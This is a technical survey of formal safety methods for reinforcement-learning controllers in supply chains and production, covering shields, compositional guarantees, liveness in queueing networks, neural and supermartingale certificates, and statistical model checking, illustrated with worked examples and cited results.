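Eight states meet the requirement, because s can be 1 to 4 and p can be 0 or 1. The program removes (1, 0), since a patient today would leave the shelf empty tomorrow whatever the pharmacist orders. It also removes (4, 1), since without a patient today the delivery would not fit. In each of the other six states at least one order is still safe, so the next round removes nothing. The shield depends only on the total s + p:

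| Units on the shelf and on the way | Orders the shield permits |
|---|---|
| 2 | one unit |
| 3 | one unit or none |
| 4 | none |

Suppose one unit is on the shelf, one is on the way, and the policy selects an order of zero. This violates no limit today or tomorrow. But if a patient comes today, tomorrow starts with one unit on the shelf and none on the way, and a second patient would then use the last unit. So the shield blocks the zero order two days before the shortage. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car that has to brake long before it reaches a cliff.

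With room for three units on the shelf, exactly one order is safe in each state, so the shield determines every order and leaves nothing to learn. With room for two, the first round removes (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the second removes the remaining states, (1, 1) and (2, 0). No policy can then meet both limits, which is useful to know before training.

Some requirements depend on the past as well as the present. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. To handle this, the engineer adds a small counter to the state and runs the same elimination.

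### Why the guarantee survives retraining

The guarantee holds because W is an invariant that contains no bad state. The run starts in W, and every permitted action keeps it there. This is true however the policy chooses its actions, so the guarantee applies equally to a neural network, a person or random choice. Brorholt and colleagues state the guarantee as a proposition about every policy of the "shielded MDP", the original MDP without the blocked actions.

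Most useful properties fail when checked against all policies of an ordinary MDP at once, because one of those policies never orders anything. The shield makes that policy harmless. On the four-unit shelf, the policy orders nothing until the total falls to two, when the shield forces it to order.

A company that retrains its policy every few weeks could therefore compute the shield once and keep it until delivery times, shelf space or the limit on demand changed. The platelet chain, by contrast, describes only one set of weights. The shield's guarantee also covers the training period, when a policy tries actions more or less at random.

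Alshiekh and colleagues describe one shield that gives the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses, and another that corrects the choice afterwards if it is unsafe. A hospital that buys ordering as a service would need the second kind, since it sees only the proposed order. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that such a shield, if built from the whole winning region, changes an action only when that action would leave the region. The engineer still has to choose the replacement. All permitted actions are equally safe, but a poor choice can waste money every time the shield replaces an action.

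### Ten production units with a shield each

In the chemical plant, each unit has a storage tank and three inflows. It can open or close the inflows every half second, but it cannot stop material from flowing out. Some inflows come free from other units, while others come from outside suppliers at prices that vary over time. Two consumers draw on units 9 and 10. No tank may reach 50 litres, and the tanks of units 9 and 10 must never run empty.

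One shield for the whole plant would be far too large to compute. Even with each level rounded to a whole litre, ten tanks have about 10¹⁷ joint states, the same kind of state explosion that stopped the vehicle planners. Brorholt and colleagues instead gave each unit its own shield, based only on that unit's level and a clock, so the units don't have to communicate while the plant is running.

Separate shields fail at first because unit 9's shield cannot protect it alone. The unit has one outside supplier, while its consumer can draw two flows at once. Each open flow carries between 2.15 and 3.15 litres per second, so in the worst case unit 9 gains 1.075 litres and loses 3.15 every half second. The elimination removes every level up to 2.075 litres, then every level up to 4.15, and after 25 rounds no level below 50 is left, since even a full tank could empty in just over 12 seconds.

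If the units that feed unit 9 never run dry, three inflows bring it at least 3.225 litres per half second, which is 0.075 litres more than the largest possible outflow. Unit 9 can then stay above zero indefinitely.

Brorholt and colleagues justify such an assumption with assume-guarantee reasoning, a standard way of splitting a large proof into small ones. They write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "if A holds, component C guarantees G". In the plant, every unit guarantees that its level stays between 0 and 50. Units 1 to 3 need no assumptions for this. Units 4 and 5 assume that units 1 to 3 keep their guarantee, and so on down to units 9 and 10. This is stricter than the original safety property, which allowed the first eight tanks to run empty, but it makes separate shields possible.

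Computing all ten shields took less than a second. The units differ only in whether they have one outflow or two, so the researchers needed only two shields, which they adapted to the other units.

The researchers compared a central shield with separate shields on a line of cars, each keeping its distance from the one in front. For three cars, they stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. They then shrank the problem by cutting the largest allowed gap from 200 metres to 50. With this smaller gap, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the 200-metre limit, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and the researchers reused it for every controlled car in a line of ten.

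Somebody has to find suitable guarantees, which the researchers call "an art". They chose them by hand and left automatic methods to later work.

### Promises that run in a circle

Suppose two hospitals each promise to lend a unit of blood whenever the other runs short. Each hospital's shield could then permit an order of zero, on the assumption that the other hospital has stock. If both order nothing and patients keep coming to both, both run out and neither can lend. Each hospital's guarantee holds only if the other has stock, so the two guarantees together don't prove that either hospital will cope.

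Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by numbering the units and letting each one rely only on units with lower numbers. This suits a supply chain in which goods flow one way, but not hospitals that lend to each other or a plant that feeds leftover material back to an earlier stage.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, June 2026) handles circular promises by certifying them all together. Its program takes a candidate set of promises, one for each agent, and checks that they jointly imply the overall safety requirement. It then runs the elimination on the whole system. It keeps a state only if it can give each agent its own list of actions such that every combination of choices from the lists is safe. The hospitals' promises would fail this test because "both order nothing" is one of the combinations.

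Adalat and colleagues use a small example to show how promises between agents can allow better outcomes. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the case where both choose 1 is unsafe. Without promises, separate shields must stop each agent from ever choosing 1, because the other might do the same. They therefore rule out the first agent choosing 1 and the second 0, even if that is the best safe outcome. Once the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can choose 1.

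The program finds several valid sets of promises before training. During training, it tries them in turn and increasingly uses those that earn the most reward. It switches sets only between episodes and never uses an uncertified one, so the search is safe.

The researchers tested their method in six simulated environments. In three, including the robot warehouse RWARE, separate shields could enforce the chosen safety requirement only if the agents could rely on promises. Where separate shields existed without promises, adding promises increased the reward, bringing it closer to that of a shielded central controller.

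The drawback of the newer method is that its elimination again covers the joint states of all the agents, along with a record of whether each promise still holds. Brorholt and colleagues' method is fast because it avoids this, and it is probably the better choice for a plant with one-way flow. A network of hospitals that lend to each other needs something like the newer method, but would have to simplify its model to make the computation feasible.

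### What the shields did to learning

Brorholt and colleagues also used the order of the units to simplify training. Safety guarantees pass downstream, because unit 9 relies on its suppliers not to run dry. But a unit's day-to-day behaviour depends on the units it supplies. For example, how much units 6 to 8 have to deliver depends on how much units 9 and 10 take. The researchers therefore trained unit 10 first, then unit 9, and so on back to unit 1, so that each unit trained under the same conditions it would meet in operation. This method, which they call cascading learning, works only if the dependencies do not form a circle.

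They compared it with a single shielded policy for all units and with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, which had no shield but received heavy penalties for violations. Costs are averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Method | Cost in the plant | Cost in the ten-car line |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded, units trained one at a time | 172 | 26,435 |
| Shielded, one policy for all units | 292 | slightly below 71,871, the cost of random driving |
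| Best unshielded policy (MAPPO) | 291 | 16,854 |

The two shielded plant policies used the same shields, so the drop from 292 to 172 comes from training the units one at a time. The shields contributed indirectly, because without them each unit would also have had to learn what to do when a supplier ran out, and the dependencies between units would have gone in both directions.

The car experiment shows that making a policy safe can worsen its measured performance. In that experiment, cost measures the distance between cars, and the safe policy's cost was 57% higher than that of the best unshielded policy. The researchers inspected the unshielded policy and found that its cars drove very close together, at the risk of a crash. A company comparing only average costs would have chosen that policy. Some of the gap may also reflect the learning methods, since MAPPO uses deep networks and the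 shielded policies did not.

### Masks, deadlines and jobs that never run

Many learned schedulers for job shops, where each job passes through several machines in a set order, already restrict the policy with an action mask. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling under Uncertainty* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) builds its mask from a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens for jobs and machines move from place to place. Each move has a condition that determines whether it is currently possible. The mask therefore stops the policy from sending a job to a broken machine or starting an operation before the previous one has finished.

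A mask and a shield both give the policy a list of allowed actions, but the shield's list accounts for consequences further ahead. A mask for the four-unit shelf would check only whether the order fits, so it would never block an order of zero.

Suppose a machine is free at nine o'clock and the only waiting job is a routine one that takes two hours and cannot be interrupted. A mask allows the machine to start it. Suppose also that an urgent job can arrive at any moment, and that it takes one hour and must finish within two hours of arriving. If the urgent job arrives just after the routine one starts, it has to wait until eleven and finishes at noon, about an hour late. A shield for the urgent deadline would therefore block the two-hour routine job, but it would allow a routine job that takes one hour.

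Lassoued and colleagues also test a mask that the network learns to imitate during training. This may speed up learning, but a learned mask is only approximate, so a guarantee requires the software to enforce the list from outside the network.

*Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) tested shields for deadlines on a single computer processor. Hard tasks may never miss a deadline, while soft tasks only incur a penalty if they do. The scheduler knows how long each job might take and when the next might arrive, but not how likely each possibility is. This is enough for a shield, because it rules out unsafe actions based only on what is possible.

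They tried two shields with deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the scores that Q-learning keeps in a table. One shield permits every safe choice. The other runs the hard job with the nearest deadline and allows soft jobs only when no hard job is waiting. This "earliest deadline first" rule doesn't require solving a game in advance.

| Tasks | Lowest possible cost | No shield | Every safe choice allowed | Earliest deadline first |
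|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hard, 2 soft | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 2 hard, 1 soft | 0 | missed a hard deadline | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 2 hard, 5 soft | not computed | missed a hard deadline | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| 4 hard, 12 soft | not computed | missed a hard deadline | 2.68 | 2.87 |

Without a shield, the policy missed hard deadlines in six of the eight systems that had hard tasks, despite a very high penalty. In the top row, the shielded policies had lower costs than the unshielded one, so a shield does not always reduce performance. Removing bad actions can make good ones easier to find. The simple deadline rule did almost as well as the full shield in the larger systems, and a scheduling team might reasonably start with it. But the rule's guarantee and these costs do not carry over directly to a delivery fleet, because the processor can pause a job and resume it later, which a van usually cannot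 do.

A safety shield can also leave some work permanently undone. In one of the researchers' examples, a hard job and a soft job arrive together every three time steps. The shield permits the best safe schedule, which completes 40% of the soft jobs with a penalty of 2 per step, but it also permits a schedule that never runs the soft task, with a penalty of about 3.3 per step. The two-hour routine job above can never run, because the shield blocks it every time.

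The reward often trains the policy to do the optional work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. An engineer can instead give the waiting job its own deadline, such as requiring every routine job to start within a day, and recompute the shield. A deadline is a safety property, so the shield can enforce it if the winning region is not empty. For the two-hour job, the region would be empty, and the workshop would need another machine or a later deadline for urgent work.

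Shields can also slow down learning about the system. In another of Busatto-Gaston and colleagues' examples, the hard task takes up so much time that the scheduler can guarantee finishing only one soft job in four. It learns how long a job takes only by completing it, so it needs more time to form good estimates. The researchers give conditions under which safe learning still works, which a program can check in advance.

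### When demand has no ceiling

A shield can exclude every violation only if the environment's behaviour is suitably limited, and in the platelet model it is not. With no weekend orders, Saturday morning's stock has to last until Monday evening. In the worst case those three days require 60 units, but the shelf holds at most 30. The winning region for "every patient is served" is therefore empty, so no shield can guarantee it.

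The bank could assume a lower maximum daily demand, but three days of it would have to fit on the shelf, so the maximum could be at most ten units. In the model, demand exceeds ten on about 18% of Wednesdays. Absolute shields suit physical limits, such as the capacity of a cold store, a tank or a loading dock, but stockouts under random demand usually need a weaker guarantee.

A probabilistic shield blocks an action only if the risk of a violation exceeds a threshold δ, instead of blocking every action that carries any risk. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the process for small grid worlds. It converts the simulated world into a model, computes the risk of each action in each state and builds the shield from a chosen threshold. In one test, an agent had to cross a slippery floor near lava. Agents shielded at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 committed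 a few violations, while an unshielded agent kept committing them throughout training. Another test used a threshold of 0 and assumed an adversarial environment, which is equivalent to using an absolute shield.

Even if each decision stays below a risk threshold, the risks can add up over a longer period. If each of the blood bank's 71 or so orders in 100 days added a new risk of 1%, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99⁷¹, or about 51%. Even a threshold of 0.1% could allow a total of about 7%, more than the 5% limit in Gross's example. The hospital should therefore ask for the risk over the whole period, which a model checker can compute for a particular policy with the shield in place.

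Risk also depends on probabilities, so a probabilistic shield needs a more detailed model than an absolute one. The computation is feasible for a single blood bank, and the lowest possible stockout probability is so small that even a very strict threshold would allow at least one order at the start. After several days of heavy demand, there might be no order with a risk below the threshold, and the shield would need another rule, such as permitting only the least risky order.

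### A wrong model or a wrong reading

With a shield, the model must be trusted instead of the policy. Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real system might do, but it need not be exact. In the chemical plant, Unit 9 stays above zero only because its three inflows slightly exceed its two largest possible outflows. If every supplying pump delivered 3% less than the modelled minimum, this margin would disappear, and the shield would keep permitting actions that are no longer safe.

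False readings can cause the same damage. If a gauge shows 46 litres when the tank holds 49, the shield permits two open inflows, because two inflows add at most 3.15 litres. The real level could then reach 52 litres. The equivalent error in a stockroom is a unit that is recorded in the computer but missing from the shelf.

The standard remedy is to treat each reading as a range and permit only actions that are safe for every value in it. Suppose the recorded total on the four-unit shelf may be off by one in either direction. If the record shows three, the true total could be two, when the pharmacist must order, or four, when the pharmacist must not. Neither ordering nor waiting is safe in both cases. Adding room for a fifth unit solves the problem, because the pharmacist can then safely order whenever the record shows three or less and order nothing when it shows four or more.

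Neither remedy helps once the system has left the winning region. If two patients come on the same day and the total falls to one, the shield has no list for that state. The operator needs a separate emergency procedure, and the guarantee does not apply again until the stock has recovered.

### Using a shield only where verification failed

A shield also takes time to run because the software has to consult it at every decision. Corsi, Amir and colleagues measured this on a simulated agent that moves around obstacles in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They trained more than 250 networks and chose the best five. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a solver found inputs for which each would choose an unsafe action.

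In a further test, the shield reduced collisions from 0.2–0.6% of results to zero. It made the software 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions and otherwise just confirmed that the chosen action was safe.

Corsi and colleagues reduce this waste by verifying the network beforehand. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions that are probably safe and regions that may not be. An exact solver then checks the first group, and any regions that fail move to the second. The software runs the shield only when the current input falls in a region that was not proved safe. The guarantee remains complete because either a proof or the shield covers every decision.

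This method also works with continuous inputs such as distances. But Marzari and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that shields of this kind had mostly been demonstrated in small, discrete settings.

For a supply chain, the extra speed has a serious drawback, because someone needs access to the weights and has to repeat the verification after every retraining, neither of which an ordinary shield requires. This may be worthwhile in a plant that makes a decision every half second. A blood bank orders once a day and should leave the shield on all the time, because nobody would notice even if the shield made a calculation take 40 milliseconds instead of one.

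## A queueing network: will every order eventually be served?

A shield can keep every urgent job on time and still leave a routine job waiting forever. Ruling that out requires a liveness guarantee, which is much harder to give when the backlog has no upper limit. Gross's platelet model avoids this difficulty because it drops any demand that stock cannot meet. In most other supply chains, unfilled orders wait, so the backlog can grow without limit.

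The methods for handling such backlogs come from data networks, computer hardware and probability theory. Their published tests do not include a supply chain, so the claim that they apply to customer orders is an inference.

### A violation that never repeats

Suppose a depot receives two orders an hour and ships one. The backlog grows by one order an hour and never returns to zero. A checker that searches for liveness violations by looking for a path into a repeating loop of states finds nothing here, because the backlog never has the same length twice.

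Real demand is random, so orders arrive at random in the two example queues below. Both queues start empty, and the server takes the oldest order first. In each step, at most one order arrives and at most one leaves, independently. In the *overloaded* queue, an order arrives with probability 0.5 and the server completes one with probability 0.3, so the backlog grows by 0.2 orders per step on average. In the *stable* queue, an order arrives with probability 0.3 and the server completes one with probability 0.5.

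"Every order gets served" can mean at least three things, and the two queues show how far apart they are.

| Claim | Stable queue | Overloaded queue |
|---|---|---|
| On every possible run, the server completes every order | False | False |
| With probability 1, the server completes every order | True | True |
| The server completes every order from the first 1,000 steps within 100 steps of its arrival | Probability above 99.9999% | Probability close to 0 |

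Orders are not guaranteed to be served in every possible run, because a run in which every attempt fails is possible. Such a run has probability 0, so every order can still be served with probability 1. An order with n others ahead of it needs n + 1 completions, and with probability 1 that many eventually occur.

The overloaded queue also serves every order eventually, but that guarantee doesn't limit how long an order waits. An order that arrives at step 10,000 has about 2,000 others ahead of it and waits about 6,700 steps, and later orders wait even longer.

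As with the two-unit shelf, the deadline turns the claim into a safety property, so a single order still waiting after 100 steps refutes it. The limit of 1,000 steps also makes the model finite, because at most 1,100 orders can arrive before the last deadline passes, but the checker must record how long each order has waited. Without a limit on the period, even the stable queue would eventually miss the deadline with probability 1, so a supplier should either promise a percentage of orders or limit the promise to a stated period.

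### What a cap does to the answer

A stronger liveness property, that the backlog empties again and again, does separate the two queues. In temporal logic this is □◇empty, "always eventually empty". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) lists this pattern as "recurrence".

The state-by-state checks described so far need finitely many states, so an engineer might cap the queue at 30 orders and send any that arrive when it is full elsewhere. With this cap, even the overloaded queue empties again and again with probability 1. Whatever its length, 30 consecutive steps that each complete an order and bring no new one are enough to empty it. Each such step has a probability of at least 0.15, so the chance of emptying the queue within any 30 steps never falls below a fixed positive number. Over unlimited time, the queue therefore empties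 with probability 1, and the same argument applies each time it refills.

Without the cap, the answer changes completely. The queue gets longer with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, gets shorter with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and otherwise stays the same. Let x be the probability that it ever becomes one order shorter than it is now. Then

x = 0.15 + 0.5x + 0.35x²,

because after a growth step the queue has to shrink twice. The solutions are 3/7 and 1, and for a queue that grows on average the right one is 3/7. A queue of 10 has to shrink ten times, so it ever empties with probability (3/7)¹⁰, or about 0.0002. The probability that it empties again and again is 0.

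*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation for a gambler who goes into debt at a casino. It also cites Orey's theorem, which shows where the argument for the capped queue fails once the cap is removed. Suppose that from every state in a set A, the probability of later reaching a set B is at least some fixed positive number. Then, with probability 1, a run that visits A infinitely often also visits B infinitely often. The capped queue meets this condition because its chance of emptying has a positive minimum, whereas without a cap that chance falls towards zero as the queue grows.

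A liveness property can therefore hold in a finite model but fail in the real queue. Raising the cap to 300 or three million does not help, because the property holds for every finite cap. Other queries on the same model reveal the problem. The queue capped at 30 empties on average only once in about 390 billion steps, or about 740,000 years at one step a minute. It also turns away 40% of orders, because 0.5 arrive per step and the server can complete only 0.3.

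The most useful extra query computes the probability that the queue reaches the cap within the planning period. The capped queue and the real one behave identically until then, so the cap can change any result for that period by at most this probability. For the stable queue over 1,000 steps, it is below one in 100 million. The overloaded queue, starting from 10 orders, typically reaches the cap after about 100 steps, and results after that point reflect the cap more than the depot.

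### Fair chances and starved orders

Policy A on the two-unit shelf failed its liveness check because a patient *could* come every day forever. A fairness assumption removes such counterexamples by excluding runs in which an event is possible infinitely often but never happens, for instance when a machine starts a job infinitely often but never finishes it. Engineers can often justify such an assumption about machines or patients.

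Making the same assumption about the scheduler would be circular, because the verification must establish whether an opaque policy keeps giving a low-priority order its turn. If the policy stops doing so, the order starves, meaning that it stays in the system forever even though the server never stops working.

Suppose a warehouse always serves express orders before routine ones, and express orders alone arrive and leave at the same rates as orders in the overloaded queue. A routine order gets a turn only when no express order is waiting. Once ten express orders are waiting, the probability that the routine order ever gets its turn is again about 0.0002, so it will probably never ship. Capping the express queue at 30 would hide this too, because the capped queue eventually empties and the checker would report that the routine order gets its turn with probability 1.

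Whether the priority rule starves routine orders depends on the load. If express orders follow the rates of the stable queue, the server has no express work in 40% of steps and can keep up with routine orders as long as fewer than 0.2 arrive per step on average. For heavier loads, the warehouse can raise an order's priority as it ages. A policy that chooses at random also avoids starvation if it gives the routine order at least, say, a 1% chance at every step. A neural network may not guarantee such a minimum, because its probabilities can shrink towards zero as the backlog grows.

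### Proving progress without listing states

If a depot stops taking orders and ships one every hour, we can prove that it will empty without listing its states, because the number of waiting orders falls every hour and cannot go below zero. Computer scientists call such a number a ranking function. It assigns each state a value that cannot fall forever, and that value falls at every step until the desired event happens, which here is the depot emptying.

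With random arrivals the backlog sometimes rises, so the proof uses its expected change, called drift. In the stable queue, a backlog of n ≥ 1 becomes on average

n + 0.3 − 0.5 = n − 0.2.

This single line covers infinitely many states. It shows that the queue empties with probability 1 and gives the average time this takes. A queue of 100 takes 100 / 0.2 = 500 steps on average. Markov's inequality then gives a rough deadline, since the probability of taking more than 2,000 steps is at most 500 / 2,000, or 25%. The true probability is far smaller, so a tight deadline requires a finer calculation.

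The margin between the probabilities of arrival and completion affects how long the queue takes to empty. If both are 0.5, the drift is zero and the queue still empties with probability 1, but the average time it takes is infinite. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues note the same result for a gambler with a fair coin. A certificate of "eventual service with probability 1" could therefore apply whether the average time is finite or infinite.

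With several queues, the total queue length may not decrease under every sensible policy, so analysts look for another score that does, such as a weighted sum of squared queue lengths. Control engineers call this score a Lyapunov function. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) treats ranking and Lyapunov functions as two classical forms of a proof certificate, and notes that engineers usually design Lyapunov functions by hand.

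### Learning while the queues are short

*RL-QN* (Liu, Xie and Modiano, 2020) uses drift to let a learned policy control queues with no cap. The learned policy is used only while the queues are short. When they grow long, the software switches to a simple policy already known to be stable.

In their basic example, one server looks after two queues and picks one at each step. Jobs arrive at queue i with probability λᵢ, and the server completes a job there with probability pᵢ. The scheduler does not know these numbers. Always serving the longest queue keeps the backlog under control whenever

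λ₁/p₁ + λ₂/p₂ < 1,

which means that the server has enough capacity for all the work. But this rule does not give the smallest average backlog.

RL-QN improves on it in episodes. In exploration episodes, RL-QN takes random actions while no queue exceeds a threshold U and records what follows. In the others, it estimates an MDP from these records as if each queue held at most U jobs, computes the policy with the lowest average backlog, and follows that policy inside a region of short queues. Episode k is an exploration episode with probability proportional to 1/√k, so exploration becomes rarer. The computed policy is a table of actions, so RL-QN's guarantee does not depend on how a neural network behaves.

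Unlike the cap in the previous example, the threshold U never makes the real system turn a job away. A queue can grow past U, and the known policy then brings it back. The system therefore stays stable even with a badly learned policy, provided that the region of short queues contains every state in which the known policy lacks downward drift. As with a shield, the guarantee comes from the component that takes over, which here is the known policy.

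Showing that the backlog is also close to the minimum requires four assumptions:

1. Some score of the backlog falls by at least a fixed amount per step, on average, when the known policy runs and the longest queue exceeds a fixed length. The score grows no faster than a power α of the longest queue.
2. The best policy for the capped system has a similar drift, whatever the value of U.
3. Some policy can take the capped system from any backlog to any other in an average time that grows at most as a power γ of the distance between them.
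4. Small errors in the estimated probabilities do not change which policy is best.

Under these assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that the expected average backlog per episode approaches a limit of at most

ρ* + O(U^(1 + max(2α, γ)) / e^U),

where ρ* is the lowest average that any policy can achieve. The O hides a constant factor, but the exponential in the denominator soon dominates. Raising U from 10 to 20 multiplies it by about 22,000.

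The theorem describes the limit after many episodes, so it does not bound the backlog in the first month. Liu and colleagues conjecture the same bound for the average over all time but could not prove it. The assumptions are also hard to confirm in practice. Liu and colleagues tested the one about travel times between backlogs by simulating the two-queue system at U = 10. The result is encouraging but cannot establish the assumption for every U. The assumption about the known policy fails if the depot lacks capacity, and a scheduler that starts without the arrival rates cannot determine whether capacity is sufficient. Liu and colleagues list inventory control among the fields with suitable stable policies, but they did not run an inventory experiment.

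The simulations support the theorem. With two queues, the average backlog was 2.38 jobs at a threshold of U = 5 and 2.24 at both U = 10 and U = 20, so a small threshold was enough. At U = 8, RL-QN cut the backlog by 23.1% and took 1.17 times as much computing time as the longest-queue rule. It also reached the optimum in a small routing problem. On a switch with four queues, it beat the known policy under uneven traffic and matched it under heavy traffic, where that policy was already close to optimal.

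With ten queues, the average backlog fell from 7.6 under the longest-queue rule to about 6. But ten queues of up to 10 jobs have 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, joint states, which is too many to solve for directly. Liu and colleagues instead used a known result for this kind of system, which is to serve the non-empty queue with the highest completion probability, so RL-QN only had to estimate ten probabilities.

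That rule is strict priority. The queue with the slowest jobs gets a turn only when the other nine are empty. The server has enough capacity for the other queues to keep emptying, so every job is eventually served. But the slowest jobs may wait much longer than under the longest-queue rule, and an average over all queues does not show this. Even an order that never ships adds only one to the average backlog. A company that uses such a scheduler for customer orders should check waiting times separately for each class of order.

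### Training a network to supply the proof

RL-QN depends on an existing drift proof for a simple policy. If a neural scheduler makes the decisions at every queue length, there may be no known score that suits it. Several groups now train a second network to produce a score, then check it with a solver. If the check passes, the score is valid regardless of how the network found it.

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, did this for computer chips. Their program runs a chip design at random alongside an automaton that follows possible violations of the property. Some automaton states are marked, and a run violates the property only if it visits marked states infinitely often. The network learns a rank V that must fall after every marked state and never rise otherwise. For each observed step from s to s′, training reduces the penalty

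max(0, V(s′) − V(s) + ε · m(s)),

where m(s) is 1 in a marked state and 0 elsewhere, and ε is a small margin. A solver then searches all possible steps for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the step joins the training data. If there is none, marked states cannot recur forever, so no run violates the property. The check covers one step at a time and needs no long chain of network copies, unlike the searches for looping and bounded liveness in the cluster schedulers.

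The method solved 180 of 194 tasks with a limit of five hours per task. The better of two commercial tools solved 156, and two academic tools solved 117 and 57. The networks had just two hidden layers, of 8 and 5 neurons. The method failed all ten tasks on one design because training got stuck. The property may still hold when training fails to find a ranking function.

The worked example resembles a stockroom in that its buffer repeatedly fills with packets and empties, but the buffer holds at most seven packets. Chips have fixed-size registers, so every queue in this work has a cap, and a proof about a capped queue does not carry over to an uncapped one. The rank must also meet its conditions on every run, so the method cannot prove a claim that holds with probability 1 but not on every run, such as the stable queue's return to empty.

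Random systems need a supermartingale certificate, a score that never rises on average and falls on average where progress is required. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained neural policies to reach a target while avoiding unsafe states, together with such certificates. Their method requires a bounded state space, which again excludes an uncapped backlog.

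Later work extends the theory to unlimited queues. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) and *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) provide certificates that prove a minimum probability for a broad class of long-run properties, including everything that linear temporal logic can express. In May 2026, Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues showed that every such property that holds with probability 1 has a certificate of their kind if the system's states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, as the states of an order backlog can. This guarantees that a certificate exists, but finding it is a separate problem.

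RL itself might help with the search. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, start from the value function V, the expected discounted reward that many RL algorithms estimate anyway. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the system is in a target state, such as an empty queue, and 0 otherwise. Under their conditions,

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

is a valid certificate that the system reaches the target again and again. They tested this and a second reward design on a grid of 400 cells with eight requirements. The certificates passed for every policy that met its requirement and failed for every policy that did not, and a conventional model checker agreed.

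The theorem assumes a single limit on the average time to reach the target from any state. A finite grid has such a limit, but the stable queue takes an average of 5n steps to empty from length n, so no limit covers every n. The certificate from RL, W, does fail for this queue. The proof rule requires W to fall by at least a fixed amount on average, but with γ = 0.99, its average fall at a queue length of 100 is less than 1% of its fall at length 1, and it approaches zero as the queue grows. The queue length itself, used as a hand-written certificate, satisfies the rule because it falls by an average of 0.2 at every length.

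Abate, Contro and colleagues left experiments on infinite systems for later work, and wrote that no method yet learned certificates from data for the full class of long-run properties. For now, RL-QN's design is more practical for a company with an uncapped backlog, because it needs a drift proof only for the simple policy.

Other work postpones part of the check until the system is running. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes a monitor that tests a certificate only around the states the system visits, because the computation needed to check the whole state space grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers monitoring for probabilistic certificates. In a warehouse, a monitor could warn staff when the backlog is no longer shrinking as the certificate requires. It could not confirm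 that a waiting order will ever ship, because any finite record of the order waiting is also consistent with the order never shipping.

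## A robot production cell: what simulated runs can establish

Statistical model checking simulates a policy and its surroundings many times, counts the runs that violate a property, and reports a result along with the chance that the result is wrong. It never lists the states, so it still works when a model is too large for exhaustive checking. For example, it can estimate how often orders ship late from thousands of runs. If a run ends while an order is still waiting, though, that run does not show whether the order will ever ship.

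In *Multi-Robot Motion and Task Planning in Automotive Production*, Wete, Greenyer and colleagues (2024) used it on a learned scheduler for welding robots. Applying their results to packing stations or loading docks is an inference, because a robot cell is not a supply chain. The statistics apply to both because they do not depend on what the simulator represents.

### Four robots and twelve welds

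In the cell, four robots make twelve spot welds on the underbody of a car. Each robot can reach seven or eight of the welds, and some welds have to wait for others. Some pairs of movements would make two robots collide, so the researchers simulate the movements in pairs beforehand and forbid the dangerous combinations. A cycle ends when all the welds are done and all four robots are in their home positions and in working order.

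The researchers modelled the cell in PRISM, a probabilistic model checker similar to Storm. The model includes how long each movement, task and interruption takes. In the experiments with interruptions, a robot breaks down with probability 0.0125 each time it receives a new task. It then has to go home for repair, and another robot can take over its task.

A controller built from this model lists the task assignments that break no rules and estimates the cycle time for each. Q-learning then chooses from the list, with elapsed time as the penalty. The researchers compared Q-learning with random choice from the same list and with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations before each choice. Each method ran for 2,000 simulated cycles.

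| Method | Average cycle, no interruptions | Average cycle, with interruptions | Longest cycle, with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.04 s | 29.29 s | 88.49 s |
| Tree search | 18.87 s | 28.58 s | 90.87 s |
| Q-learning | 18.80 s | 28.26 s | 92.49 s |

Learning reduced the time by 1.3% without interruptions and by 3.5% with them. These gains are small, and Wete and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They found no safety violation under any method.

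### What the clean runs support

The researchers specified several requirements that must hold with probability 1. For example, two robots must never have the same task, no robot may stay interrupted forever, and the cell must keep completing cycles indefinitely. They write that they checked such properties against the model, but they publish verification figures only for a weaker one, P≥0.98(◇ cycle completed). PRISM tested it by simulation and returned "true" after 113 runs, which took about four seconds.

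PRISM used the sequential probability ratio test, which decides after each run whether it has enough evidence to stop. For a threshold p, it compares the hypothesis that the true probability is at least p + δ with the hypothesis that it is at most p − δ. Between the two is an "indifference region", where either answer is acceptable. If the first n runs all succeed, the test returns "true" once

((p − δ)/(p + δ))ⁿ ≤ α/(1 − α),

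where α is the permitted chance of error. With p = 0.98, δ = 0.02 and α = 0.01, the left side is 0.96ⁿ, which first falls below the limit at n = 113. Wete and colleagues do not state δ, but these settings fit their result exactly. They also got 113 runs in all 20 versions of the cell that they tried, up to ten robots with 40 tasks, which suggests that no run ever failed.

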